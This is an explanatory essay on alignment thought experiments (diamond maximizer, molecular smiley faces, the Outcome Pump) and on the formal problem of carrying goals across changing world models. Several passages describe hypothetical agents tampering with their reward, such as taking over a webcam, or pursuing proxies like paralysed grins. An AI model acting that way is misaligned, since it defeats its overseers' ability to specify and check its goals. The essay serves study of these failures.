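# Diamond Maximizers, Molecular Smiley Faces and Other Thought Experiments About Goals That Denote the Wrong Thing

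## What the thought experiments are and the terms they use

The diamond maximizer and the molecular smiley face are thought experiments from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Each describes a machine that is good at reaching a definite goal, but the result is useless or disastrous because the goal picks out something other than what the designers had in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the best-known versions of both.

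In the diamond case, engineers try to build an agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, chose diamond because, unlike human values, it has a precise physical definition: carbon atoms, each covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Suppose the engineers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. They write the goal as a count of carbon atoms, and the agent's software treats atoms as basic objects. Experiments then show that the world consists of quantum fields, with no basic carbon atoms for the agent to count. A person would redefine "carbon". According to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website that hosted much of Yudkowsky's technical writing, the agent would instead keep maximizing diamond within whatever far-fetched hypotheses still contained basic atoms.

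The smiley-face case began as a criticism of a real proposal. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard suggested that engineers first train simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then hard-wire what those machines had learned as the basic values of far more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that a category learned from examples of smiles might also include microscopic models of smiling faces, which would not appear in training. A superintelligent machine that could build things molecule by molecule might make astronomical numbers of these models, which would be an extremely good result by its own measure.

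In both thought experiments, the fault lies in the link between the machine's goal and the world. Neither machine is malicious or has to be mistaken about the facts, and the diamond agent ends up understanding physics better than its makers. Both rank outcomes consistently and plan competently. More intelligence therefore does not automatically repair the fault, and it may make the consequences larger.

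### The terms

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as high as it can. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave a simple example in a 2017 talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. It comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. If the broom were a program, its utility function would be 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty.

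A maximizer is an agent that searches for the action with the highest expected utility, however unusual that action is. To find the expected utility of an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that action, then adds up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

For the broom, the sum reduces to the probability that the cauldron ends up full. A broom that is 99.9% sure of success therefore still has a reason to fetch another pail.

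The probabilities come from the agent's world model, the internal picture of its environment that it uses to predict the effects of its actions. The broom's world model might include the distance to the well and the volume of a pail. An ontology is the set of kinds of things that a world model treats as existing, such as atoms, fields or people. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that uses classical physics and has an ontology containing atoms. Its goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by how the atoms in it move. If its programmers replace that ontology with a quantum one, there may be no atoms left for the agent to refer to. De Blanc uses "model" and "ontology" almost interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because an agent can revise its world model without changing its ontology,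 as the broom does when it discovers a leak.

A referent is the thing in the world that a concept picks out. For example, the referent of "the morning star" is the planet Venus, whatever a stargazer believes about it.

The intended concept is the one the designers meant the goal to use. A proxy concept agrees with it in familiar cases but differs elsewhere. Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016) describes an AI meant to put a strawberry on a pedestal. To teach it, one person places objects in front of a webcam while another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. "Strawberry" is the intended concept. "Object that makes the second person think she sees a strawberry" is a proxy concept, which differs from the intended one once the AI can make a convincing plastic strawberry. "Anything that gets the button pressed" is another proxy. A proxy can fit the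 training data better than the intended concept does. For example, if the second person slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, only the button concept accounts for the label.

A learned representation is a pattern of activity inside a trained network that stands for some feature of its input or of the world. For example, a network trained on animal photographs might contain a pattern that appears whenever the picture shows fur. Finding that pattern does not show whether the network has any goal concerning fur.

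### Three failures that look alike

Discussions of these cases often run three failures together, because from the outside all of them look like a clever machine doing something idiotic.

One problem is a lost referent, which occurs when the goal's terms match nothing in a revised world model. The diamond agent has this problem. Its definition of diamond was carefully drawn and adequate under the old physics, but the agent lacks a translation from the old terms into the new ones.

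The molecular smiley faces are an example of a wrong boundary, where a learned category includes unfamiliar things that the designers would have excluded. The machine's world model may be entirely correct. It can represent a tiny face as a few molecules across with no person behind it, and the machine's category of smiles can still include that face. Labelled examples of tiny faces would help, but someone would have to think of supplying them.

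No amount of labelling helps when the thing labelled is only a sign of what people want. Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky grants Hibbard a perfect classifier, one that accepts every human expression Hibbard would label a smile and rejects everything else. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well. Once it is strong enough, it takes people's faces, wires them into permanent smiles and makes copies. These count as smiles exactly as intended, but smiles mattered only as evidence of happiness, and the machine can now produce them without making anyone happy.

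Keeping the last two apart clarifies the dispute with Hibbard. In a message of 5 June 2006, responding to a draft of the smiley-face argument, Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do and would certainly not be "fooled" by tiny pictures. That is a serious answer to the charge of a wrong boundary, but it doesn't address the wired faces, because in that case the machine has recognized everything correctly.

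### Some shorter cases

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a case similar to the smiley faces, in which a superintelligence given the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a grin. Bostrom calls cases like this "perverse instantiation", which Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, explains as fulfilling a goal in a way that is literally correct but unintended. In Petersen's comparison, the goal "maximize smiles" leads to tiny molecular faces, while "make us smile" leads to paralysis. The word "us" rules out the molecules, because only human faces now count, but it doesn't solve the deeper problem. So the paralysed faces are best read as a mere sign. Someone could argue that a frozen grin is not a smile, which would make this a boundary failure. That depends on what the designers would have accepted as a smile, and a judge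 working from photographs would probably accept the grin.

The burning building comes from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a story that features a device called the Outcome Pump rather than an AI. The pump contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time unless a specified outcome occurs. It can also make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. If the pump has a 99% chance of resetting time when a coin lands heads and a 1% chance when it lands tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In the story, a man in a wheelchair wants to save his elderly mother from a burning building. He shows the pump her photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump also has a Regret Button, and it makes futures in which the user presses it less likely,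 but a falling beam crushes the man before he can press it.

That wish referred correctly to the woman, the building and the distance between them. But nobody wants distance from a building for its own sake. It stood in for rescue, so the case belongs with the mere signs. Patching the wish does little good. If the wisher forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes all of a person's morality. In May 2024 he added a note to the essay because readers were citing it as a prediction that AI would fail to understand human values. He wrote that the essay is about how much information it takes to specify what a machine should want, not what a machine can understand or predict.

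Mickey really does want a full cauldron, so the goal he gives the broom has the right referent, as far as it goes. Soares traces the flooding of the workshop to two other causes. First, the utility function leaves out most of what Mickey cares about. A fuller version might subtract 10 if the workshop floods, add 0.2 if the result is funny and subtract a million if somebody dies, among many other terms. Second, the broom is a maximizer. Its utility is capped at 1, but there is nearly always some way to make success a little more probable, so it keeps pouring in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim.

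| Case | Goal as given | What the agent brings about | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond maximizer | Carbon atoms bonded to four others | Unclear, since its new world model contains no basic atoms | Lost referent |
| Molecular smiley faces | Whatever a trained classifier counts as a smile | Microscopic smiling faces | Wrong boundary |
| Wired faces | Human smiles, perfectly classified | Real faces fixed in a smile, then copied | Mere sign |
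| Facial muscles | People smiling | Paralysed grins | Mere sign |
| Burning building | Mother far from the building's centre | An explosion that throws her clear | Mere sign |
| Cauldron | A full cauldron | A full cauldron in a flooded workshop | Incomplete instruction |

### How the cases arose

The argument over smiles is the older of the two. In 2003, Yudkowsky objected on the mailing list SL4 that "tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the proposal in Hibbard's 2001 column. Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that any truly intelligent machine would build a rich model of human happiness on top of the simple signals, much as a baby's responses to warmth and milk grow into love for its mother. By 2006, Yudkowsky was circulating a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, in which he replaced the mannequins with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard protested. Yudkowsky defended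 the criticism on 6 June 2006, saying that it applied to supervised learning in general, and Hibbard set out his side in *Reply to AIRisk* the same year.

De Blanc's 2011 paper dealt with a different problem, which it called an "ontological crisis", in which an agent's goal is not defined in its new world model. Its worked example was a robot-like agent in a corridor that turns out to be longer than the agent believed. De Blanc discussed human values only at the end, suggesting a study of how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. The Arbital articles of the mid-2010s restated the problem using diamonds, and Yudkowsky's page on the diamond maximizer dates from April 2015. So for some years the diamond argument was about a definition that somebody had written down, unlike the smile argument, which was about a category that a machine had learned. Alex Turner's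 *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) applied the diamond example to learned goals, with a story about how fairly simple training might produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds without necessarily maximizing their number.

### Writing a goal and training one

De Blanc describes writing a utility function by hand as looking at the agent's ontology and assigning utilities to the states in it. The programmer has to be able to understand the ontology, which is usually easy if she designed it but may be impossible if the agent learned it from experience. She also has to define her terms. Bostrom, whom Petersen quotes, observes that no programming language has "happiness" as a basic term, so a definition would ultimately have to use mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. Petersen adds that paperclips are hardly easier to define, since the programmer would have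 to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation.

Training replaces the definition with a procedure in which engineers supply examples or scores, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights in small steps so that its outputs match the examples better or score higher. In a note to his talk, Soares writes that machine vision researchers found it hopeless to specify a cat by hand but not too hard to specify a system that learns to recognize one, and he thinks the same could plausibly hold for human values. Hibbard held a similar view by 2012. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he compared hand-written values to the grammar rules that linguists spent generations formulating, which worked poorly in software, while statistical learning from real usage did better.

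A designer who writes a definition knows what it covers but may be wrong about the world in which it will be applied. If the designer trains a network instead, they may have little idea which concept it learned, even though they know which examples they used.

Hibbard's 2001 design falls between the two, because the system learns its category of happiness but engineers then install that category as the goal by hand. Engineers still do something similar during training when they score a network's outputs with a reward model, a second network trained to predict human approval. The finished language model normally runs without the reward model. Any goals it has came from the same process that gave it its concepts, so it may have learned the intended concept well and still pursue a proxy.

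## The diamond maximizer: how a goal can lose its object when physics is revised

Diamond can be defined in one line, so the problem avoids the complexity of human values. Arbital's version simplifies the problem further by giving the agent unlimited computing power, so it can't fail for lack of intelligence. The agent also meets no other agents like itself, and its processor is separate from the physical world, so it never has to reason about its own hardware.

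Two difficulties remain. One, which Arbital calls "unknown substrate", is that the programmers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of. They can say that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons and that protons consist of quarks, but they can't rule out something beneath the quarks. The other is "unknown representation". Even if the programmers knew physics perfectly, they would still have to find the diamonds inside the agent's world model, which might be a vast array of unlabelled numbers.

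### Counting diamonds inside AIXI

AIXI is an idealized agent that learns about its surroundings from scratch. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). At each step, the agent outputs an action and receives an observation, such as a webcam frame, and a number called the reward. It treats every computer program that turns actions into observations and rewards as a hypothesis about its environment.

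Shorter programs start with more weight. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), so a program of 1,000 bits starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with 1,010 bits. In the simplest version, a program drops out as soon as it predicts an input wrongly. The agent then compares plans, where a plan says what to do after every possible input, and picks the one with the highest value:

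V(plan) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × R(q, plan)

The sum runs over the surviving programs, and R(q, plan) is the total reward that program q predicts if the agent follows the plan. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted in the same way. Nobody can run AIXI because the calculation is uncomputable, so Arbital works with a finite version called AIXI-tl, which considers only programs below a certain length and running time.

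To turn AIXI into a diamond maximizer, the programmers would have to replace the predicted reward with a predicted amount of diamond. They know that each program's outputs are predictions of webcam data and reward, but they don't know how to interpret its inner workings. A program that predicts well presumably contains some description of the environment, which could be in any format.

In an extreme example from Arbital, a successful program might simulate a large universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves, then give that civilization a reason to predict AIXI's next input. A function that counted diamonds would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, decode its thoughts and identify a concept resembling diamond. Even then, the function would work only if someone in the civilization had already estimated how much diamond AIXI's surroundings contained.

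A change to the formula doesn't help with this. In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), Alex Mennen made utility depend on the program itself:

V(plan) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × U(q, plan)

Mennen wanted to stop the agent from tampering with its own inputs, and the formula removes that incentive because U measures what happens in the world that q describes rather than what the agent observes. But U has to work out everything that happens in the program and decide how desirable it is. For diamonds, that task contains the entire problem of unknown representation, because writing U requires already knowing how to find diamonds in an arbitrary program.

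*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function over the agent's history. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if a long enough stretch of the history determines the utility as closely as one likes. This is a much wider class of goals, but the history is still a record of what the agent did and what reached its sensors. Because such a goal depends only on that record, programmers can evaluate it without looking inside any of the programs, but they can't use it to refer directly to diamonds in the outside world.

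An agent rewarded for webcam pictures of diamonds could earn its reward without making any, by building a second machine to take over the webcam and feed it such pictures. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give a general reason to expect this. An agent that learns about its goal through observations can't separate the message from what it is about. If people send a high reward when the world is to their liking, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that.

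The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* illustrates the point with a box that displays a number. A camera reads the number and the agent receives it as a reward. As long as the camera has a clear view, "raise the number on the box" and "raise the number the camera sees" fit the agent's experience equally well. The agent then runs a sensible experiment to tell them apart, putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the box. The reward matches the paper, so the agent rejects the hypothesis about the box and adopts the one about the camera, which is the wrong goal.

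### AIXI-atomic

If the programmers can't read arbitrary hypotheses, they can restrict the agent to ones they can read. Arbital calls the resulting agent AIXI-atomic. Each of its hypotheses is a simulation of a universe of classical atoms, and all the simulations use the same format. Each atom is an object with an integer for its type and a list of the atoms bound to it. Carbon is type 6, so the utility function counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four other type-6 objects. The programmers designed this format, so they no longer have the problem of an unknown representation.

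Purely classical physics gets some ordinary facts badly wrong. For instance, it implies that a hot object should radiate unlimited energy at short wavelengths. So the example adds whatever ad hoc rules the simulations need to reproduce everything the programmers had observed when they built the agent. The agent also has to know where it is in each simulated universe, so Arbital supposes that each one contains a single hypercomputer, with a fixed rule for converting the simulated light that hits its webcam into predicted images.

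At first, the agent should work as intended. Its simulations predict its observations, the type-6 objects in them correspond to real carbon, and plans that make more diamond get higher scores. Then the agent runs experiments that its programmers never tried and finds evidence for nuclear physics and quantum mechanics.

A chemist who wanted diamonds would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would keep pursuing diamonds. Arbital calls getting an agent to do this the utility rebinding problem. Rebinding means redefining a goal's terms so that the goal applies within a new world model. AIXI-atomic has no procedure for rebinding. It can't even formulate the chemist's hypothesis directly, because all its hypotheses describe universes in which atoms are basic.

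The agent therefore has to explain quantum experiments using classical atoms. It could treat every strange result as a separate exception to the rules, or it could suppose that an enormous computer, built out of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The second hypothesis is better by the agent's own standards, even though it sounds ridiculous. Genewein and colleagues note that any universal computer can imitate any other if it has an interpreter program of fixed size. The giant computer acts as that interpreter. Describing it adds a fixed number of bits to the hypothesis, while the list of exceptions grows with every experiment.

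As an invented example, suppose the computer takes 100,000 bits to describe and each strange reading takes 10 bits to list as an exception. After 10,000 readings, the two explanations are equally long. Each further reading multiplies the odds in favour of the computer by 2^10, or about a thousand.

The agent now believes that it is living in a simulation. It also believes that the diamonds it can dig up or manufacture are patterns in the computer's memory and contain no type-6 objects. The utility function applies to the outer universe, which includes the computer's atoms and whatever surrounds the computer. The agent will therefore choose the actions that it expects to produce the most diamond in the outer universe.

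Arbital says the resulting behaviour isn't obvious. If the computer's memory happened to contain carbon, for example, the agent might favour simulated events that pushed that carbon into the right arrangement, and our own universe would gain diamonds only by coincidence.

### Why correct physics does not help

It is natural to blame the agent's strange belief, and to suggest that the programmers should simply allow it to consider quantum universes. But suppose they do this and leave the utility function as it was. The function finds no type-6 objects in a universe of quarks, so it gives every such universe the same utility, c. Let p be the probability that the universe consists of basic atoms after all, and let D(plan) be the amount of diamond that the agent expects from a plan if it does. Then:

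EU(plan) = p × D(plan) + (1 − p) × c

The agent can't change which physics it has been living under, so p is the same for every plan. The second term is therefore also the same for every plan and drops out of the comparison. The best plan is the one with the highest D(plan), however small p is, as long as it isn't zero.

An agent that assigned zero probability to universes of quarks would also choose the plan with the highest D(plan). The two agents act in exactly the same way, even though one accepts quantum physics and the other can't. This is why Arbital describes AIXI-atomic as an agent that cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

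Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes a version in which the agent can adopt the right physics. Programmers train a system to produce diamond, using examples labelled with the number of carbon atoms bound to four others. They hard-code a tool that connects the labels to the system's world model by finding the atoms in it. The system later develops a nuclear model, with protons, neutrons and electrons in place of basic atoms, and the tool may find nothing. If so, the system is indifferent between all outcomes under the hypothesis it considers almost certainly true, and its choices depend on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist.

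On the invented figures above, a direct quantum hypothesis would outweigh the giant atomic computer by a factor of roughly 2^100,000, but an ideal maximizer would still act entirely for the sake of the atomic computer. A real machine probably wouldn't, because standard double-precision arithmetic can't represent a positive number much smaller than 2^−1,074. The machine would round p to zero, every plan would tie, and its next action would depend on how its software broke ties.

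Hibbard considered another outcome in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which proposes defining an agent's utility through specifications that pick out objects in a learned model of the environment. If nothing in the model matches the specifications, the agent either fails or keeps searching its environment for something that does. So the argument gives good reason to expect that an agent will stop pursuing diamonds when its goal loses its referent, but what it does instead depends on its design.

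### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Suppose the agent does rebind its goal, using one of the methods that de Blanc and later writers have suggested. It must now define "carbon" in terms of protons and neutrons. Most carbon nuclei are carbon-12, with six of each, but a carbon-14 nucleus has six protons and eight neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds, so a crystal of it would have the structure of diamond, though it would be heavier and would decay into nitrogen over thousands of years. The agent has to decide whether its goal includes making such crystals.

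The original definition doesn't specify whether carbon-14 counts, because the old ontology had only one kind of carbon atom. The agent could learn everything about the physics of carbon-14 and still have to decide whether it counts. If the programmers had known about neutrons, they could have defined carbon to allow any number of them, but the example assumes that they didn't know.

Arbital draws a parallel between this choice, which looks arbitrary and harmless for diamonds, and the choice of how to redefine "person", which is neither. Someone who has met only human beings and objects such as rocks can easily sort everything into persons and non-persons. Chimpanzees are harder to classify because they have many of the brain regions and abilities that people have, including some empathy and means-end reasoning, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and lack recursive language. Once "person"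 means a certain arrangement of brain regions and abilities instead of a whole human being, the definition will either include or exclude chimpanzees, so whoever writes it makes a moral decision, perhaps without noticing.

Borderline cases matter more to a maximizer than their rarity suggests. Carbon-14 makes up a minute fraction of natural carbon, so whether it counts hardly affects how much diamond exists today. But a maximizer makes whichever qualifying thing takes the fewest resources to produce. If a very simple mind barely qualified as a person and took far fewer resources to create than a human being, an agent told to maximize the number of persons would have reason to create only that kind of mind.

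Arbital suggests separating these judgements from the more formal question of how the agent should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope. Everyone would agree on the right answer to that question, but when the article appeared, it could offer no candidate formula that would produce it.

People face a version of the same problem. Arbital's example is somebody who learns that the world consists of atoms and the void, and wonders what that means for love, free will or even other people. On this account, the person's desires are tied to their ordinary mental representations of people, and a description in terms of atoms doesn't trigger those desires. The comparison is suggestive, but most people who study physics still love their families. They don't need a written rule for translating "family" into particles, presumably because their concept of a family never depended on a theory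 of particles.

### Why a limited agent would meet the problem sooner

An agent with limited computing power would also need concepts that don't depend on particles. A one-carat diamond contains about 10^22 atoms, far too many for any practical computer to list. The agent would need a multi-level world model, which describes the same world at several levels of detail and lets the agent use whichever suits the task. In Arbital's example, the agent thinks about the shape of an aeroplane's wings for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering.

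Suppose the agent starts with atom-by-atom models of small crystals, and the programmers' counting rule works on those. The agent then discovers that replacing each list of atoms with a single entry for "diamond, 0.2 grams" lets it predict just as well with much less memory. Its beliefs about physics haven't changed, but its models no longer contain any type-6 objects for the rule to count. Arbital expects a computational discovery like this to come much earlier than a physical discovery about what diamonds consist of. That is plausible, since a learning system may revise its representations throughout its training, while revolutions in fundamental physics are rare.

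The rule could also fail without returning an obviously wrong answer. Suppose the agent reorganizes its model and the integer 6 now stands for silicon. Silicon crystals have the same structure as diamond, with each atom bound to four others, so the rule would keep returning high totals while the agent stockpiled silicon.

AIXI itself never revises its world model in this way. It starts with every hypothesis it will ever have, and learning only shifts weight among them. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of world models in AI, divides them into three levels. A first-level model predicts the next step, and a second-level model simulates longer sequences of events, but the model stays fixed at both levels. At the third level, the system revises its model when the model systematically fails. Programmers have the most reason to worry about unknown representation in a third-level agent,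 because it may replace a format they have already learned to read.

Multi-level models might also be part of a solution. If the goal refers to diamond at the level of visible stones, and the model tracks how that level relates to the ones below, then a change in the theory of atoms needn't affect the goal. Soares thought that progress on this would require a better understanding of how algorithms can build such models from sensory data. According to Arbital, nobody had yet proposed a formalism for doing probability theory with multi-level maps, even one that assumed infinite computing power.

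Researchers have since developed parts of one. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) builds on causal abstraction, a set of tools for relating a detailed causal model to a coarser one. Under one definition, a researcher selects the relevant variables in the detailed model and maps them onto the variables of the coarse model. The researcher can then reach a coarse prediction either by calculating the result in the detailed model and translating it, or by translating first and calculating in the coarse model. The distance between the two answers is the abstraction error, and the models are consistent if it is zero. For example, a simulation of carbon and oxygen atoms should agree with the coarse rule that a diamond burns if someone heats it enough in air. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) applies the same idea where the detailed model is a neural network and the coarse one is a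 model that people can understand.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept in one model is guaranteed to be recoverable from another. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variables must account for all the statistical dependence between the observations. Under those assumptions, the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second agent's if and only if each observation alone is enough to determine the first agent's variable.

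The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Any large portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, one portion provides no further information about another. Something similar may be roughly true of the material in a large crystal, since any chip from a diamond shows what the rest is made of. If so, a new theory that made the same predictions about the chips would have to contain the information needed to identify diamond. That is more hopeful than Arbital's picture, but an agent would still need some reason to attach its goal to the recovered concept, and the theorem doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts.

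### Which steps depend on the artificial set-up

AIXI-atomic has a fixed set of hypotheses about physics and a hand-written rule for counting diamonds. A modern AI system is unlikely to have either, and only some parts of the argument depend on them.

| Step in the argument | Needs fixed hypotheses? | Needs a hand-written rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can count diamonds inside an arbitrary program | No | Yes, or another fixed tool for reading the program |
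| Rewarding pictures of diamonds fails | No | No |
| The agent believes in a giant atomic computer | Yes | No |
| The agent acts only for the sake of fundamental carbon | No, if the rule treats all other universes alike | Yes, or another fixed tool |
| Rebinding decides whether carbon-14 counts | No | No |
| A more efficient representation breaks the goal | No | Yes, or another fixed tool |

The giant computer is the most memorable part of the story, but also the easiest to remove. The agent believes in it because the programmers banned every better explanation. An agent that could consider quantum physics would not need to believe in the computer, and much the same failure occurs in Soares's example, which has no such ban.

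The counting rule is harder to dismiss, because a rule need not be written by hand to fail this way. In Soares's example, the system learns from labelled outcomes but still fails, because the tool that connects the labels to the world model stays the same while the model changes. Any design with a fixed connection like this can fail the same way. A commenter on Arbital's page objected that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example, which tempts people to specify a world model and define diamond within it. The objection is strongest against designs with a fixed connection, since a system might instead learn what "diamond" refers to and update that along with its other beliefs.

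A neural network that learns its goals and its concepts in the same training run may have no separate connection between them that could break. When its representation of diamond changes, whatever drives its decisions might change too, or might keep responding to the old pattern of activity. We can't learn which would happen from the thought experiment, because its agent has a fixed utility function.

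The result about tiny probabilities also depends on the agent maximizing expected utility and never treating a probability as too small to matter. An agent that stopped and asked for help when its goal no longer matched anything would not go looking for fundamental carbon, though its programmers would still have to give it a way to notice the mismatch. In the silicon example, the agent would have no mismatch to notice, because the count looks normal.

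## Ways of carrying a goal from an old world model to a new one

An agent that notices its goal no longer fits its world model needs a way to restate the goal. A goal defined by sensor readings would still apply under new physics, but de Blanc rejects such goals because they are only a proxy for what people want the agent to do to its surroundings. His 2011 paper instead proposes matching each state in the new model to the old state or states it most resembles, and valuing it accordingly.

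### De Blanc's translation

The method applies to models with a finite list of states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. Let U be the utility function on the old states. A map called φ connects each new state to old ones, and φ(t | s) is the probability that it gives to old state t when the new state is s. The translated utility function, written U∘φ, is an average over the old states:

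U∘φ(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t)

If φ matches a new state to a single old state with certainty, the new state gets that old state's utility. If φ splits a new state evenly between an old state with utility 1 and another with utility 0, the new state gets a utility of 0.5.

Finding φ is the difficult part. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are nearly identical in structure, φ should be nearly one-to-one. He therefore looks for φ together with a second map, φ⁻¹, which runs from old states to new ones and need not be an exact inverse.

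A good pair of maps between the old and new models should preserve predictions. Given a state in the new model and an action, the agent can predict the result directly, or it can translate the state into the old model, predict the action's effect there, and translate the result back. Both methods should give the same prediction, and the same should hold when the agent starts from a state in the old model. Translating a state in either direction should also preserve the observations predicted from it.

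De Blanc measures every disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as one predicts outcomes drawn from the other less well. He adds up the disagreements over all states and actions, together with those about observations, and chooses the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize the total.

Nobody has to understand the new model's states to do this, because the calculation uses only the models' predictions. That is an advantage over a rule that counts objects in a fixed format. De Blanc imagined that a programmer would write a utility function for one comprehensible ontology and software would translate it into all the others before anyone switched the agent on.

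### Four squares that turn out to be five

De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes to be four squares long. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that reduce the total disagreement. The program found several different stopping points, and the best result from ten runs gave this φ:

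| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how φ divides a new square among the old ones. Each row gives the new utilities for an agent that wants only to stand on that row's old square. For old square 4, the old utilities are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Averaging them with each column's shares as weights gives the bottom row, which assigns 1 to the new right end and 0 to every other square. This goal carries over exactly, as most people would expect.

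If the goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares, the translated utilities would be those in the third row: 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. A maximizer would walk to the fourth square and regard the middle square as about half as good.

This happens because the old third square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right, and no square in the longer corridor has both properties. The fourth square is one step from the right end, so stepping right has the same effect there as it did on the old third square. The middle square has no good match in the old model. In the new model, stepping right from it always leads to the fourth square. Going through the old model instead gives that outcome a probability of only about 36%, and puts the agent at the right end about half the time.

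Whether the fourth square is the right answer depends on why the programmers wanted the third. Suppose they wanted the agent to change a lamp above that square, but left the lamp out of the model. If the overlooked square is to the right of the lamp, the lamp hangs over the middle square and the agent will stand in the wrong place. If it is to the left, the lamp hangs over the fourth square and the agent will be right. De Blanc's calculation gives the same answer in both cases because it uses only the two models. The agent can't investigate whether the middle square "really is" the old third one, even though the 0.496 looks like a probability.

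The goal of staying away from both ends avoids this trouble. Its translated utilities are 0, 1, 0.999, 1 and 0, and the missing thousandth is only rounding. The agent can see whether it is at an end, but it can tell the interior squares apart only by counting steps, because they all look alike. Goals that depend on a visible difference therefore survive the translation, but a goal that picks out a single interior square depends on the count, which was the part of the old model that was wrong.

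Wentworth and Lorell's theorem explains why visible differences are safer. Suppose the agent stands still and looks twice, and both corridor models agree on how often each view occurs. Either look shows whether the agent is at the left end, the right end or neither, so any model that accounts for the agreement between the two looks must contain that information. Neither look shows which interior square the agent is on. Another agent could satisfy the theorem's conditions with the first look as its only hidden variable, and nobody could recover "the third square" from that. Wentworth and Lorell use the same construction to prove that their condition is necessary as well as sufficient. They also show that the result weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately.

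### The limits of the method

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says that it isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. A model with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, so a map between two such models would have about 10^18 entries. He lists several cases that the method doesn't cover, including agents that get new sensors or motors, models with time steps of different lengths, and continuous models. The method also lacks an efficient way to find maps between large ontologies with internal structure, which a diamond maximizer would need.

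He also questions the method's reliance on a distinction between uncertainty about which model is correct and uncertainty about which state the world is in. A programmer might instead use one large model, assign utilities to some of its states, and have the agent generalize to the rest. That would remove the need for a translation between models, but the agent would need a good rule for generalizing.

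The search also returns a φ even when every φ is bad. De Blanc expects two models of the same reality to resemble each other, which is reasonable for corridors. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that models at different levels of description don't line up perfectly and may seriously contradict each other, and that things people value may not appear in the better model at all. Even the best translation could then be very bad, and an agent that simply adopted it would get no warning. Engineers could at least check how much the models still disagreed after the search.

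### Searching the new model for the thing itself

An agent that only wants diamonds could search its new model for them instead of translating every state of its old one, provided that the new model is searchable. Arbital therefore suggests restricting the agent's hypotheses to a readable language that can still describe almost any environment. One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, which represents the world as variables that influence one another over time. The hope is that the best hypothesis in such a language would already treat diamond as a natural category, perhaps on a list that the programmers know how to find.

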